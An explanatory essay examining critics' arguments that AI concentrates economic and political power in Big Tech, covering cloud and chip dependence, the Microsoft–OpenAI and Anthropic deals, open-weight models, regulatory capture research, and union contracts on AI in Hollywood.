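# AI Ethics and Tech-Power Critics on AI and the Concentration of Economic Power

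## What the critics mean by concentrated power

Tech-power critics are researchers and campaigners who treat artificial intelligence (AI) mainly as a source of power for the companies that control it. Their chief target is Big Tech, the largest US technology companies: Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. These companies own much of the computing equipment and data that AI needs, sell AI to employers and governments, and lobby over the laws that govern it. The critics want governments, courts and workers to limit that power now, and give far less attention to what more advanced AI might do.

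The best-known group among them is the AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded in 2017 and which was originally based at New York University. Whittaker had started a research group at Google and Crawford was a principal researcher at Microsoft, according to CNBC's *Silicon Valley is stumped*. The institute's early work covered biased software and facial recognition, which several US cities banned after local campaigns. In 2021 some of its members went to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that enforces consumer-protection and competition law, to advise the office of its chair, Lina Khan, on AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT during their last month there, and the institute has said the period clarified its later course.

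That course took shape in April 2023 in the annual report *2023 Landscape: Confronting Tech Power*. Kak and Myers West (2023) wrote it with research and editorial help from Whittaker and others. They identify one core problem with AI, the concentration of economic and political power in the technology industry, especially in Big Tech.

### Three kinds of power

The critics use "concentrated power" to mean control by a few firms over resources, markets, workplaces or public decisions, when others cannot easily escape or contest that control. A large firm does not have this kind of power if its customers can leave and a regulator can overturn its decisions.

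The definition covers three kinds of power that do not always go together. Market power is the ability to dictate terms because customers and rivals have few alternatives. Kak and Myers West cite Microsoft, which in 2023 threatened to cut off customers' access to its search data if they used it to build competitors to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. A firm has control of infrastructure when others run on its systems. When an Amazon storage service failed in 2017, several hospital systems failed with it. Political influence is the ability to shape the rules, through lobbying, through trade agreements that restrict national regulators, or by persuading officials that regulation kills innovation.

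A hospital would still lose its computer systems when its cloud provider (a company that rents out computing capacity) had an outage, even in a market with ten cheap providers. Influence over law does not require a dominant firm either. In September 2022 ten industry associations, which each represent many companies, jointly opposed legal liability for the developers of general-purpose AI models under the European Union's AI Act. Evidence for one kind of power is therefore weak evidence for another. The AI Now Institute's own emphasis has also shifted. Its 2025 *A Roadmap for Action* listed the means by which the industry hoards power as control over information, gatekeeping of infrastructure, support for political allies and the weakening of people's ability to act for themselves, and did not include market share.

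### Three advantages, and the barnacles

Kak and Myers West trace Big Tech's lead in AI to three advantages. The first is data. Firms with the most data on people's behaviour can build better consumer products, and they buy other companies to get more of it. When Amazon acquired the healthcare company One Medical, two FTC commissioners warned that US health-privacy law exempts records stripped of names, so Amazon could use them for its own purposes. The second is compute, meaning the chips, software and data centres that train and run AI models. Compute is expensive but costs less per unit at scale, and only a handful of companies run their own.

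The third advantage, geopolitical standing, differs from the others because companies get it from officials rather than owning it. A government that sees its technology companies as assets in a contest with China has reason to help them and not to restrain them. Kak and Myers West object that this view equates Big Tech's continued dominance with American economic strength.

They draw their best-remembered claim, that AI start-ups are "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech", from the second advantage. It means that start-ups rent their servers from the large firms and, as a rule, compete to be bought by them. The claim about buyouts has held up less well. The AI Now Institute's 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, listed the leading companies as Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic had grown into major AI developers without selling themselves, though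 Microsoft had backed OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had backed Anthropic. The claim that start-ups depend on Big Tech's money and servers still needs an answer.

Kak and Myers West also argue that AI often does not work as its makers claim, producing high error rates and discriminatory results. The argument about power does not depend on this claim, because if the systems work well, more hospitals, employers and ministries will rely on them and find it harder to stop using them.

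The critics single out five companies, although a whole industry sells AI, partly because these firms exemplify many separate harms, from surveillance to inequality. They also set the pattern for other companies. After Google and Facebook showed that advertising based on personal behaviour was profitable, commercial surveillance became the business model of the internet. Each of the five is also a single point of failure, because so much of the economy runs on their systems.

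### Priorities and remedies

The report's four strategic priorities are to make companies show that they do no harm, to coordinate areas of policy that are now handled separately, to notice when industry has made a reform ineffective, and to use worker organising and shareholder pressure as well as legislation.

The burden of proof comes first because otherwise journalists and regulators have to investigate harms after they happen. Kak and Myers West compare AI with finance, where the effects of a large firm's actions are diffuse and hard to predict but can be severe. Repeated financial crises have led to wide agreement that the firm must demonstrate its own compliance. Food and medicine are regulated in a similar way.

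They argue that some uses call for a bright-line rule, a flat prohibition that needs no case-by-case weighing of risk. Their example is emotion recognition, software that claims to infer a person's feelings, which they would ban everywhere, and especially at work. (The report has a chapter on algorithmic management, the use of software to direct and discipline workers.) Such a rule is easy to apply and hard to weaken, though it will also forbid the occasional harmless use.

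Merger control is a structural remedy, a rule about who may own or combine businesses. Kak and Myers West wanted Congress to pass the Platform Competition and Opportunity Act, a bill that would treat a dominant platform's purchase of an actual or potential competitor as invalid unless the platform could show otherwise. They also wanted authorities to consider data when reviewing mergers. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority did so when it rejected Meta's purchase of Giphy, a library of animated images, partly because Meta could have required Giphy's customers, including TikTok and Snapchat, to hand over more user data.

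Data minimisation limits what data firms may collect. In this scheme, which joins up policy areas, it serves as competition policy and AI policy as well as privacy law, because a firm cannot train a system on data it never collected.

### The case against relying on audits

An audit of an AI system checks how it performs, often for bias. By 2023 audits had become a favoured response to AI's harms on both sides of the Atlantic, and the AI Now Institute devoted a chapter of the report to arguing that they should not be the main response.

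The institute's first complaint is that auditors lack an agreed standard. The EU's Digital Services Act tells large platforms to audit for systemic risks to fundamental rights, which leaves auditors free to choose the risks least awkward for their clients. Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithm-auditing firms, has said she would never agree to audit Facebook because its harms are too diffuse for any template. The institute also objects that outside audits put the work on researchers and affected communities, who have the least money, while the companies hold the data and decide who sees it. Its final objection is that audits can displace stronger measures. Microsoft supported a facial recognition law in Washington State that required audits and consultation when many campaigners wanted to ban police use of the technology.

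The institute does see a use for inspection. It credits independent audits by journalists and academics with starting much of the public pressure on the industry, and it approves of regulators who inspect a system against a clear legal standard, as Australia's competition regulator did with the travel site Trivago. Its own remedies would also need such checks. A company would need evidence to prove that it does no harm, and someone would have to find out whether it is obeying a ban on data collection. The institute's objection is best read as a claim that lawmakers should decide what is forbidden before auditors look for it.

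### From economic power to political power

The critics' account assumes that economic power turns into political power. If it did not, ordinary competition law might be enough. The usual name for the danger is regulatory capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives the economist George Stigler's classic formulation, that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation, which then works mainly for the industry's benefit.

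Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of this in news coverage. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, ranging from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", and applied the list to 100 articles. They drew 25 of these at random from a pool they had collected themselves. The other 75 came from a Google News search for coverage around three global AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, between October 2023 and March 2025. The search returned 24,629 results. The team kept only Reuters stories, filtered them by words in the title and then by relevance, and sampled from the 181 that remained.

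Two researchers read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same ones for 44, and none of the same ones for 35. They then discussed every difference and dropped any label they could not agree on, which left 249 instances.

| | Researchers' own collection | Reuters sample |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 25 | 75 |
| Instances of capture | 79 | 170 |
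| Instances per article | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Articles with no capture | 0 | 11 |
| Articles showing lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Articles showing a "revolving door" between office and industry | 24% | 5% |

The first explanation for the wide gap between the two columns is that the researchers built their own pool from stories about regulation and capture. The Reuters column is fairer, but lobbying mostly happens out of sight, so the 3% figure for lobbying reflects what Reuters reported and is little guide to how much took place. The most frequent categories overall were attempts to shape public debate and "elusion of law", the team's term for breaches or strained readings of existing antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. In 49 of the articles, the researchers also found a narrative justifying the conduct, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

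Birhane and colleagues state that their study is descriptive, and that it measures neither the extent of capture nor any effect on what regulators decided. There is a problem of definition as well. Much of what they count is opposition to rules or defiance of them, which is some way from Stigler's idea. A company that ignores a privacy law may be powerful, but that law is one it failed to acquire. (If regulators then decline to enforce it, the word capture fits better.)

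The larger gap for the critics' argument is that the study makes no comparison. To show that concentration produces political influence, one would want to compare concentrated industries with fragmented ones, or the same industry before and after it consolidated. Birhane and colleagues study "Big AI", which includes OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the older giants. One of their background examples counts against the argument, since Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, a start-up. Good connections can evidently give a company some of the influence that market share would.

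Interviews give a similar picture. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how the industry influences US policy. Fifteen named agenda-setting, 13 named advocacy and 10 named influence over academic research. These are informed opinions about how companies exert influence, and like the news study they don't show what results. The known outcomes are mixed. Microsoft got what it wanted in the Washington law, while US courts ruled in 2024 and 2025 that Google had maintained illegal monopolies in search and in advertising. It seems safe to say that the companies try hard to shape the rules and sometimes succeed, but how much of that success they owe to concentration has not yet been measured.

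### Is competition the cure?

The critics disagree about what should replace the present market. The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group in Washington and Brussels, wants a more competitive one. Its *AI in the Public Interest* (2023) presents rigorous competition policy as the way to make AI benefit the public, and *Stopping Big Tech from Becoming Big AI*, a later report with the software company Mozilla, urges regulators to act before a few giants dominate the field. In its advice to the White House, the institute (2025) asked for a competitive AI industry that would be the world's leader and protect the country's security. This is close to the language Kak and Myers West had listed among Big Tech's advantages.

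AI Now once said much the same. In May 2023 it told reporters that competition law was "central to regulating generative AI", and Myers West argued for break-ups in the Financial Times' *Competition authorities need to move fast and break up AI*. Two years later, in *Artificial Power*, the institute wrote that nobody can fight tech oligarchy "without rejecting the current industry trajectory around large scale AI". Besides market power, it now objected to the building of ever larger models, to the effects on jobs, energy supply and public services, and to the assumption that AI should be at the centre of innovation.

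The proposed tools have changed less than the aim, and the AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* still proposes to keep cloud providers out of the market for AI models and to stop chip designers from investing in AI developers. AI Now and Open Markets held a joint event in November 2023, and Open Markets later contributed its proposals to the People's AI Action Plan, a coalition programme that AI Now also promoted.

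AI Now's doubt about competition has an economic basis. A company that delays a product for six more months of testing bears the whole cost of the delay, including customers lost to faster rivals, while much of the harm from a premature release falls on other people. More rivals make the delay more costly. A large prize for arriving first can also corrupt oversight. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of private regulators for AI, warns that companies may find ways to reward regulators for approving their systems, and that these rewards could outweigh anything a government offers.

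Kak and Myers West give an example of how promoting competition can make surveillance worse. Google planned to stop other companies from tracking its browser's users across websites, while it could still observe them directly. Publishers complained that this would entrench Google, and the British competition authority opened an investigation. The textbook remedy, making Google share its data, would have helped its rivals but spread the surveillance to more firms. Kak and Myers West would rather ban everyone from collecting the data.

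There is less evidence that rivalry has hastened harmful releases. AI Now complained in 2023 of a "frenzied speed of rollout" and in 2025 of firms rushing inaccurate and insecure products to market, but it also describes that market as dominated by a few companies. A few rivals may be enough for a race, in which case adding more might change little. Competition also has a benefit here, since customers can punish a careless supplier only if they can switch to another.

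Bright-line rules ease part of the conflict. A ban on emotion recognition at work applies to a start-up as much as to Microsoft, so no firm gains by being the first to sell it. A break-up doesn't ease the conflict, because even a successful one would replace a few dominant companies with several independent ones building large models. Open Markets would count that as a success, but AI Now, given its position since 2025, would not.

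## Dependence on a few firms' computing power and data

The critics' economic argument starts from what AI developers need and who owns it. It has four premises:

1. Leading AI models need very large amounts of compute and data.
2. A few firms own most of both.
3. A developer without its own supply must rent from those firms or become their partner.
4. The owners therefore gain revenue and control, whichever developer wins.

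If all four hold, the rise of OpenAI and Anthropic leaves Big Tech as strong as before, or stronger.

### Resources and methods

Whittaker (2021) made an early version of the argument in *The Steep Cost of Capture*. She held that the celebrated advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and compute held by a few large technology companies, rather than from fundamental breakthroughs in technique. Accounts of that decade usually start with AlexNet, a neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012. Researchers had studied neural networks for decades, and AlexNet succeeded largely because it had over a million labelled photographs to learn from and graphics chips fast enough to process them. This supports Whittaker's point about the importance of resources but not her point about concentration, since three researchers at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet on two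 video-game graphics cards.

Better methods also mattered more than Whittaker's account allows. *Computational Power and AI* (2023), Vipra and Myers West's guide for the AI Now Institute, cites an OpenAI estimate that better algorithms let developers match a 2012 model in 2020 with 44 times less compute. The use of compute in large-scale models grew faster than efficiency, doubling about every 9.9 months, which amounts to more than an 800-fold increase over eight years. A long run of small improvements in algorithms is compatible with Whittaker's denial of any fundamental breakthrough. But gains in efficiency and compute multiply each other, and companies would hardly have bought so much compute if they had lacked methods that could use it well.

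Leading AI developers clearly need a great deal of compute. Vipra and Myers West estimate that the full cost of training GPT-4 was probably more than $100 million. Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, although that sum also covers running its models for customers.

Whittaker also argued that academics who need corporate resources to study AI give companies influence over what they study. She compared this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished dissenters. Vipra and Myers West report that the largest academic model of recent years used only 1% of the compute of the largest industry model. Universities therefore cannot run the biggest experiments alone, but this gap does not show whether companies use that dependence to steer or suppress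 research. Reuters reported in 2020 that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in AI research, which is direct evidence of pressure inside a company but weaker evidence about universities.

### The supply chain

Computing power reaches an AI developer through several companies. One designs the chip, another manufactures it using a third company's machines, and a cloud provider installs thousands of chips in a data centre and rents them out. In 2023, Vipra and Myers West found that a few firms controlled each stage. The table adds 2025 market shares from the research firms TrendForce, for manufacturing, and Synergy Research Group, for cloud services.

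| Stage | Main firms | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, followed by AMD and Intel | Only these three designed the most advanced graphics chips in 2023 |
| Chipmaking machines | ASML | Sole supplier of the equipment for the most advanced chips |
| Manufacturing | Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), followed by Samsung and Intel | TSMC had 70–80% of revenue from the most advanced chips in 2023, and about 70% of all contract chipmaking in mid-2025 |
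| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 32%, 23% and 10% in early 2023; 29%, 20% and 13% in late 2025 |

High costs keep newcomers out of chip manufacturing. A chip factory cost about $7 billion in 2017 and more than $20 billion by 2023. The barrier in chip design is partly software. Nvidia's CUDA system lets programmers use its chips for general computing, and developers have built so many tools on it that switching to a rival's chips means learning new tools and rewriting a lot of code.

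The three largest cloud providers held 65% of their market in early 2023 and 62% in late 2025, so their combined share stayed high but did not rise during the AI boom. These figures cover all cloud computing, and the share of AI work alone may differ. The companies that dominate the other stages, Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, are not among the five that the critics call Big Tech, and their interests sometimes conflict with those of the cloud providers. Nvidia gave smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave preferential access to its best chips, partly to stop the largest ones from gaining too much power over it. Google and Amazon design their own chips, which reduces their need for Nvidia's.

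So the evidence that a few firms own most compute is stronger than the evidence that Big Tech does. The AI Now Institute replies, in the chapter on the AI market in its 2025 report, that the newcomers are not independent. When CoreWeave went public that year, its filings showed heavy debts and an almost complete reliance on large customers such as Microsoft, with which it was supposed to compete.

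The premise about data has less support. OpenAI and Anthropic built leading language models without owning a search engine or a social network, although Google and Meta hold behavioural records that nobody else can obtain and that are valuable for advertising. AI Now's 2025 chapter itself puts more weight on what it calls ecosystem power, meaning control over access to customers. Google can offer its Gemini model to everyone who uses its search engine, and Microsoft can sell its Copilot assistant inside office software that businesses already have. If models become cheap and interchangeable, as AI Now expects, that access will be worth more than the models.

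### Microsoft and OpenAI

According to Vipra and Myers West, after Elon Musk left OpenAI, it needed more computing power than a charity could afford, so it set up a for-profit partnership and later accepted a $10 billion investment from Microsoft. In return, Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, became OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power, and Microsoft gained the exclusive right to sell its cloud customers access to OpenAI's models.

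The money then returns to Microsoft in two ways. OpenAI spends much of it on Azure, and it also pays Microsoft a share of its revenue. The AI Now Institute put that share at 20% in 2025. If a customer pays OpenAI $100, Microsoft receives $20 as its share, and if OpenAI spends a hypothetical $50 of the $100 on Azure, Microsoft receives that too. Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, so it gains if OpenAI becomes more valuable.

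Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including revenue-share payments (Prior, 2026, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*). In the following quarter it recorded $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of its total revenue and more than it made from Xbox or from search and advertising (Bishop, 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Microsoft has to buy chips and electricity to earn this revenue, and it does not disclose the profit.

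The FTC's staff examined this partnership and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (January 2025). They found that the cloud providers had obtained equity, revenue shares and certain consultation and control rights, and that the developers had promised to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. The staff warned that such terms could make it costly for a developer to change suppliers, deprive other developers of compute and engineers, and give the cloud provider sensitive information about a rival. They did not conclude that any partnership broke the law.

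Since then Microsoft has lost control over OpenAI while gaining revenue from it. In early 2025, according to AI Now, Microsoft could block OpenAI's conversion into an ordinary for-profit company. It allowed the conversion that October and received about 27% of the new company and OpenAI's promise to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services, but gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts. By July 2026 it had also given up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products, according to *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026).

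The dependence is also mutual. Corden (2026) reports in *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* that about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI, and in June 2026 OpenAI owed Microsoft $6 billion in unpaid bills. A supplier that relies this heavily on one customer has less freedom to raise prices than the critics' argument implies.

### What open models change

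David Widder, Whittaker and Myers West argue that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are not a way out of this dependence. They make the case in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in Nature in 2024, which developed their 2023 paper *Open (For Business)*. They grant that openness can bring transparency, because outsiders can examine the model, and reusability and extensibility, because others can use the model or adapt it through further training.

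Open models do not come with computing power. A researcher who can inspect a model still cannot afford to train its equal, and a business that downloads one still needs servers to run it. Adapting a model is far cheaper than building one, but whoever adapts it inherits the choices of the company that trained it. That company may also gain, because outsiders improve its model for free and grow used to its software. Widder and his co-authors point out that large companies absorbed many earlier open-source projects in similar ways.

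In January 2025 the Chinese start-up DeepSeek tested part of this argument by releasing an open-weight model that rivalled OpenAI's latest with a fraction of the compute. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% in a day. The AI Now Institute replied that the low figure covered only the final training run, and that the newest models also use a lot of compute while working through a question. It added that Amazon's, Meta's and Apple's shares rose the same day, as one would expect if cheap models help the companies that distribute them.

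Moonshot, another Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. A month later the model led all open-weight models on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best open-weight models still trail the leading closed models by some months, and may owe part of their quality to those closed models. AI Now noted a widespread belief that DeepSeek had "distilled" an OpenAI model, meaning it had trained its own model on the OpenAI model's outputs. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of doing this on an industrial scale, according to The Next Web. If the agencies are right, these companies' cheaper models depend on another company first paying to develop a leading one.

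Both cases show that a company outside Big Tech can build models nearly as good as the best, which weakens the premise that only the owners of the largest data centres can compete. Neither case changes who owns the computing power, as Widder and his co-authors would expect. But whether power is concentrated depends, by definition, on how easily others can escape it, and open weights help with this more than the critics acknowledge. A hospital can get a closed model only from its developer and that developer's partners, but it can run Kimi through any of several competing hosts or on a machine it buys itself. In 2023 a server with eight of Nvidia's best chips cost $300,000 to $400,000, which is a lot for a start-up but not for a large hospital. The cloud provider also earns less. If the hospital runs Kimi on Amazon's servers, Amazon gets paid for the servers but has no stake in Moonshot like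 the one it has in Anthropic.

### Anthropic's accounts

Until 2026, outsiders had to judge most of this from press reports and leaks. US law then required Anthropic to publish its finances before it sold shares to the public.

Anthropic's accounts contradict the AI Now Institute's 2025 claim that the industry was "without a clear business model or pathway to profitability" and was selling an unproven technology with "little market demand". Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on computing capacity bought at short notice and at high prices, and also cited $2 billion in charges for matching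 its employees' charitable donations. There is plainly a market for AI and a path to profit within it, although one profitable quarter does not prove that the business will last, and customers may be willing to pay for AI that does not make them more productive.

The same accounts support the premise that developers must rent. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed leases worth about $321 billion that had not yet begun, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. By November its spending commitments of all kinds came to about $895 billion, most of it for compute and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace, and Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*,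 counts about $214 billion of the commitments as conditional or open to termination.

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes three ways the two companies profit from Anthropic. First, they rent it compute, and Anthropic must pay Google at least $121 billion by 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by 2036 even if it does not use the capacity. Second, they resell its models and keep a fee. The cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 11% of Anthropic's revenue in 2023 and about 44% between January and September 2026, which is the best evidence yet for AI Now's point about paths to customers. Third, Amazon and Google together own 28% of the company, a stake that had gained roughly $260 billion on paper when Anthropic went public. Both also sell competing models. Lina Khan, who opened the FTC's inquiry into these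 deals, said the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a structure in which the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters and a separate trust can choose a majority of the board. Any control the cloud providers have must therefore come through their contracts. Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers could put their own need for compute first, or learn things about its business that help them compete. Companies routinely list such risks in a prospectus, so the warning is not evidence that Amazon or Google has done either.

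Anthropic is also trying to depend less on Google and Amazon. It has agreed to buy up to $120.5 billion of compute from Musk's company SpaceX, and its "Anthropic Direct" programme will lease dedicated data centres from other partners, as Forlini reports. The minimum payments to Google and Amazon make up about a quarter of its total commitments. Having other suppliers gives Anthropic some bargaining power, but it still depends on large firms. Musk also owns a rival AI developer, and Google and Amazon are among the companies offering to finance the new infrastructure.

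### Do the cloud owners win either way?

The AI Now Institute claims that "the house always wins", which is largely right about competition between developers. Microsoft earns money from OpenAI, Amazon from Anthropic, and Google from both Anthropic and its own Gemini. If any of the three leading developers won, at least one cloud provider would earn revenue, though the providers would not all benefit equally.

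AI Now also expects the cloud providers to benefit whether compute is scarce or plentiful. If it is scarce, they can charge more for it. If models become more efficient, each answer costs less to produce and people ask for more of them, an effect that economists call the Jevons paradox. The providers gain from this only if total spending rises, so if the price halves, use must more than double. Anthropic's results fit this pattern so far. Price cuts and discounts cost it about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, by Nolan's account, yet its revenue rose by $5.4 billion. Better models will have attracted some of those customers, so lower prices don't explain all of the growth.

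The claim is weakest if the whole market collapses. AI Now argues that Big Tech could turn its data centres to other work, cancel leases, and leave electricity companies and their customers to pay for power plants that nobody needs. Large users' minimum contracts with utilities last only about two years on average. But AI Now concedes that buildings full of specialised AI chips are hard to convert, and the owners now have much more than buildings at stake. Amazon's and Google's gains on Anthropic depend on its current share price, and a contract that binds Anthropic to pay until 2036 is worth little if Anthropic cannot pay. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the chip designer Broadcom has also agreed to lend up to $42 billion for Anthropic's chip leases at 9% interest, which Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in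 cash. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could lose both its loan and one of its largest customers.

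## Power over work and the response of labour unions

Power over work is the ability to set pay, pace, monitoring and job content without workers' consent. Employers hold this power, and most of them don't make AI. A supermarket chain that rents scheduling software from a start-up can have a great deal of power over its cashiers' work without having any power over the AI market.

An employer can gain power over workers without cutting jobs, as when a warehouse keeps all its staff but uses software to set how fast they pack. The threat of job loss adds to that power, because people who fear for their jobs accept worse terms when bargaining. The two problems still need separate remedies, because limiting monitoring doesn't save jobs and redundancy pay only helps the workers who leave.

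### Algorithmic management

Kak and Myers West's chapter on algorithmic management covers the use of software in hiring, scheduling, monitoring, pay and discipline. It cites an Amazon plan to schedule warehouse staff by the muscles each task uses, and a report on Californian ride-hailing drivers who lost their work through an app.

These critics argue that the employer's power comes from information. If a ride-hailing company's records show that a driver will take almost any fare late in the evening, the company can offer him less than it offers another driver, and neither can see the other's offer. The legal scholar Veena Dubal calls this algorithmic wage discrimination.

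Kak and Myers West also assert that workplace surveillance has "little to do with productivity, efficiency, or safety" and that the systems are "designed for control". This is hard to accept as a general statement, since an employer that speeds up its warehouse packers presumably wants more parcels packed and uses control to achieve that. The argument holds without this claim, because even if the software raises output, the workers had no say in how much strain they would bear for it.

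Many proposed laws would make employers disclose what their software does. Kak and Myers West think disclosure is necessary but insufficient. It doesn't restore wages that an algorithm has cut, and workers often lack the time and expertise to interpret the data. Software vendors can also claim trade secrecy to avoid disclosure. Consent also means little at work, where people who refuse a system may lose their jobs. Kak and Myers West would therefore ban emotion recognition, algorithmic wage discrimination, monitoring outside working hours, and monitoring in private places such as bathrooms and workers' cars.

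The European Union has adopted some protections for people who find work through apps. Its Platform Work Directive, still a proposal when Kak and Myers West wrote, bans platforms from processing data on a worker's emotional state and requires a human to decide on dismissals. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

### Organising as a check on AI companies

Kak and Myers West call organising by technology workers one of the most effective ways to prevent harm. The people who build a system know about it before journalists or regulators do, and the company needs their labour. In 2018, after thousands of Google employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons.

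The AI Now Institute made worker organising one of five strategies in its 2025 roadmap and widened the purpose of organising from improving working conditions to protecting public institutions as well. Its immediate concern was DOGE, Elon Musk's federal cost-cutting team, whose officials said that AI could automate government tasks and help judge whose job was "mission critical". Federal employees' unions had already drawn public attention to the cuts, and the institute proposed campaigns with them to connect the cuts to a longer history of reducing public services in the name of efficiency.

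Gains won by protest alone have proved easy to reverse, while a signed contract is harder for an employer to withdraw. Kak and Myers West report that technology companies fired many of the first organisers, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

### What the writers won in 2023

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents about 11,500 film and television writers, struck for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI. The contract that ended the strike binds the major studios and streaming services and is the best-known example of collective bargaining over generative AI.

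Under the contract, AI cannot be a writer, and text it generates is not "source material", the category for a novel or article that a script adapts. Writers' credits, and some of their pay and rights, depend on these categories. Without the rule, a studio could generate a draft with ChatGPT, hire a writer to fix it, and treat that writer as the adapter of an existing work. The rule prevents the generated draft from reducing the writer's credit or rights.

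Under the Hollywood writers' contract, a company that gives a writer AI-generated material must disclose that it is AI-generated. GameSpot's *Everything Hollywood Writers Got In Their New Contract* explained that writers may use AI if the company agrees. The company cannot require them to use it. This leaves the choice of tool partly with the worker, which is unusual because most office employees have no right to refuse the software their employer buys.

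The two sides did not agree on training data. The contract preserves the guild's ability to challenge the use of writers' existing work to train AI, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2023), but it does not forbid that use or set a price for it.

None of these rules requires a studio to hire anyone, though other clauses do, including one that requires studios to employ two writers during production on some series. According to the WGA's summary of its 2026 contract, the industry has shrunk, reducing the number of jobs and straining the guild's health fund. The summary does not attribute this to AI, but the case shows that a union can gain power over work while its members lose jobs.

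### Actors' replicas and the contracts of 2026

Actors had a different problem, because a studio can copy a face or a voice. Their union, SAG-AFTRA, struck for 118 days in 2023 and won what it described to members as the first "consent and compensation guardrails" on AI. A producer who scanned an actor to make a digital replica had to describe the intended use, get the actor's consent, and pay for the days the actor would otherwise have worked. An actor could therefore refuse a particular use, which a writer could not do in the same way because a studio usually owns the scripts it commissions.

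Both unions negotiated again in 2026 without a strike, and both accepted four-year contracts instead of the usual three-year ones. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) compares several of the actors' new terms with the old ones.

| Subject | Contract of 2023 | Contract of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Replica made from ordinary film footage, without a scan | Status unclear | Same protections as a scanned replica |
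| Replica that the producer did not make | Consent needed, but no minimum fee | At least the day rate, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live actor would earn them |
| Replica used to dub a film into another language | No consent needed | Consent needed for films that start shooting from July 2027 |
| Wholly synthetic performer | Notice to the union and bargaining | Producers do not intend to use one in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value" |
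| Licences to train AI | No specific duty | Notice to the union, and talks on request |

The term on synthetic performers is weaker than a ban, because producers only state their intentions. But they must show that the synthetic performer adds value beyond what a replica of a real actor could, and an arbitrator can award damages above the fee a human would have earned. Without the damages provision, a studio that broke the rule might owe only what it would have paid an actor. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that union leaders expect the terms to keep the use of AI actors minimal. Members ratified the contract with 91.4% in favour, according to Screen Daily.

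Another new clause protects strikes, which would cost studios much less if they could keep filming with replicas while actors refused to work. It bars producers from using a replica during a strike when they need the actor's consent and the actor could refuse to work. The clause covers only replicas, so a synthetic performer good enough to play the lead in a film would still weaken a strike.

Neither union won control over AI training. The writers' 2026 contract keeps the 2023 rules and requires companies to notify the guild when they license scripts to train a commercial AI system. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including payment to writers, but the company need not agree to pay. SAG-AFTRA won stronger terms from advertisers in 2025. According to the union's announcement, that contract bars anyone from using performers' data to train AI without their consent and sets the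 fee for a replica's performance at one and a half times the normal session fee. The stronger training clause does not cover film studios, which are different employers.

### Enforcement and coverage

A rule about AI is hard to enforce if workers cannot tell when it has been broken. A writer who receives a synopsis from a studio executive depends on the studio to disclose whether ChatGPT wrote it. The writers' 2026 contract adds arbitrators to hear claims. After its ratification, Tom Fontana, president of the guild's eastern branch, said in a WGA statement that the guilds would turn to enforcement and monitor trends in AI.

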